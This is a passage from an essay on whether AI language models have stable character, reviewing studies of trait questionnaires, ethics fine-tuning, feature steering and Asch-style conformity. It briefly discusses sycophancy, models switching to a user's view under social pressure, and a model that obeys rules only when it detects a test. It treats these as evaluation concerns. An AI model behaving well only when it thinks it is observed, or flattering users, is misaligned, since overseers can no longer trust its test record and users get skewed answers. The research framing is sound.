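Mischel doubted that questionnaires reveal much about what people do, and the same doubt applies to models. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve fine-tuned models questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait score and behavior in a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

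This comparison is less fair to the models than it seems. Psychologists compare different people, who vary a lot. Han's team analyzed each model separately to see whether it acted more agreeably on the runs in which it had described itself as more agreeable. Fine-tuned models describe themselves in much the same way every time, so there is little variation in their self-descriptions from which to predict behavior. The study also defined honesty as how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, which has little to do with lying for gain.

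Another part of the study avoids the first problem. Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, which greatly changed how the models described themselves. They then gave the models a moral dilemma twice, adding a user's contrary opinion the second time. The models told to be agreeable were no more likely to switch to the user's view. Apparently, what a model says about its character can change without its conduct changing. The largest models came closer to the human pattern, with 82 percent of links in the expected direction for one large Qwen model. The gap may therefore have narrowed since.

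### Signs of general dispositions

Fine-tuning might still create something broader than a collection of habits. Del Pinal's team first trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to be helpful without regard for safety. More than 90 percent of its answers to a test of harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned copies of it on four constitutions. Three came from major schools of ethics: consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), Kant's ethics of duty, and virtue ethics. The fourth described an assistant that defers to human authority.

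Some copies learned from ordinary helpful examples and only one kind of harmful request, either for help with harassment or for help with illegal acts. They became much safer across the whole test, which included weapons, computer crime and misinformation. Even the worst copy cut its unsafe answers by about 56 percentage points, though it still gave them about a third of the time, which is far from dependable. In every test request, a user asked for something harmful and the right response was to refuse, so the result could still be a fairly local trait of refusing such requests.

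The researchers then asked whether each copy agreed with statements typical of its own ethical outlook, although none had trained on such statements. Copies trained on the consequentialist constitution tended to endorse consequentialist statements, and those trained on the duty-based one endorsed statements about duty. The deferential persona carried over least to these statements. The copies trained on virtue ethics agreed with virtue ethics, but so had the original model, so their agreement shows little about the training. Agreement with a statement is also weak evidence of conduct, as Han's results suggest. The refusals that Del Pinal and colleagues report are better evidence because refusing is itself conduct.

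Researchers can also intervene inside a model, which they can't do with a person's honesty. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a method that breaks the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high in the trait and one low, and looked for a feature that was active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other. They checked that the difference remained when they reworded the reactions. Then they strengthened or reversed the feature while the model gave advice on a new set of everyday situations.

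| Trait | Share of high-trait choices, feature reversed | Unaltered model | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

A single internal feature therefore affected choices in many situations, at least for four of the traits, though the effect on openness was tiny. Mischel and Shoda's simulated people had no inner quantities corresponding to general traits, but Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that this model has them. However, they applied the same push in every situation. Without it, the model might activate the feature strongly in some situations and hardly at all in others. Their percentages are also averages, so the push may have done nothing in some situations.

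Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found such variation in two models of similar size, reported in *Beyond Static Personas*. They looked for the internal units that differ most in activity when a model plays opposite personalities, such as an extravert and an introvert. Which units these were depended on the topic of conversation, and they could differ as much between two topics within one trait as between two traits. But questions on the same topic produced similar patterns of activity, and related topics produced related patterns. These models, at least, seem to contain both a general disposition and an if–then signature, much as Fleeson concluded about people.

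### When a test looks like a test

All these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like one. Okamoto's team tried to prevent this by putting their purchasing assistant in an ordinary office chat, which they say suppresses behavior that depends on recognizing a test. That may be true, but a made-up company with five neatly listed suppliers could still look artificial. Psychologists have the same problem with people, and have disputed whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. The problem may be worse for models, because their training text can include descriptions of famous experiments and even the test questions. Rerunning a test thousands of times doesn't help, because the same clue is present in every run. If a model obeyed rules only when it detected a test, like Kleingeld's politician in front of the cameras, its excellent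 test record would be almost no use for predicting its behavior at work.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Researchers can return a model to exactly the same state and ask again, so they can estimate its probability of acting well on a single occasion. The estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points with 100 runs, and to within about 2 with 2,500. Nobody can measure this probability for a person, because each occasion happens only once.

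Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, used this advantage to study conformity. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the lengths of lines after others had all given the same wrong answer. The new study asked six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families to fill a blank in ten sentences, 100 times each. The models then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the less favored one. When a model had sometimes written that word itself, reading that ten others had picked it raised the word's share of the answers by 49 percentage points on average. The share did not rise when the word was far in meaning from the model's usual answer. One run per model would have missed this, because a single answer cannot show whether a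 model gives it always or only 40 percent of the time.

Psychologists usually observe many people a few times each, so they can measure whether people keep their rank order across situations but not how dependable each person is. Researchers who study language models observe a few models many times, so they can measure how dependable each model is but have too few subjects to measure rank order well. With twelve models, a correlation between two situations must reach about .58 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are too similar to count as independent subjects.

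It is also unclear what corresponds to a person. It could be the trained model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the persona that appears in one conversation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes behavior as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise, much as Fleeson might. It cites a finding that one personality prompt led to different behavior in four conversational settings. The stable level can belong to the model, the prompt, or both. Unlike a person's character, it can change abruptly when the developer releases a new version, so Wang recommends repeating tests of pressure after every update.

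The situations differ even more. A student late for a talk has less time, a faster pulse and someone waiting for him, while a model is only given a sentence saying that it is late. A model's situation is mostly text, which a researcher can read in full, but reading it doesn't reveal how the model processes it, just as watching a person doesn't reveal how they understand a situation. Temptation is harder still to reproduce. An auditor who reports a client's job offer gives up a job, but the model that reported one lost nothing, so its conduct, even if correct, isn't evidence of the self-control that people admire in an honest auditor.

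Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, concludes that steady behavior doesn't amount to character. On this account, a system would also need something like a body to look after, so that events could go well or badly for it, continuity over time, so that its experiences built up into a history, and a view of itself that connected this history with lasting values. Aristotle would surely have agreed that a virtuous agent needs more than reliable output. An employer who only wants to know whether a purchasing assistant will follow the law next month doesn't have to settle whether it has character, because predicting its behavior requires only stable dispositions. But Zare also asks for evidence that good behavior survives changes in incentives and circumstances, and a cautious employer needs to test for the same thing.
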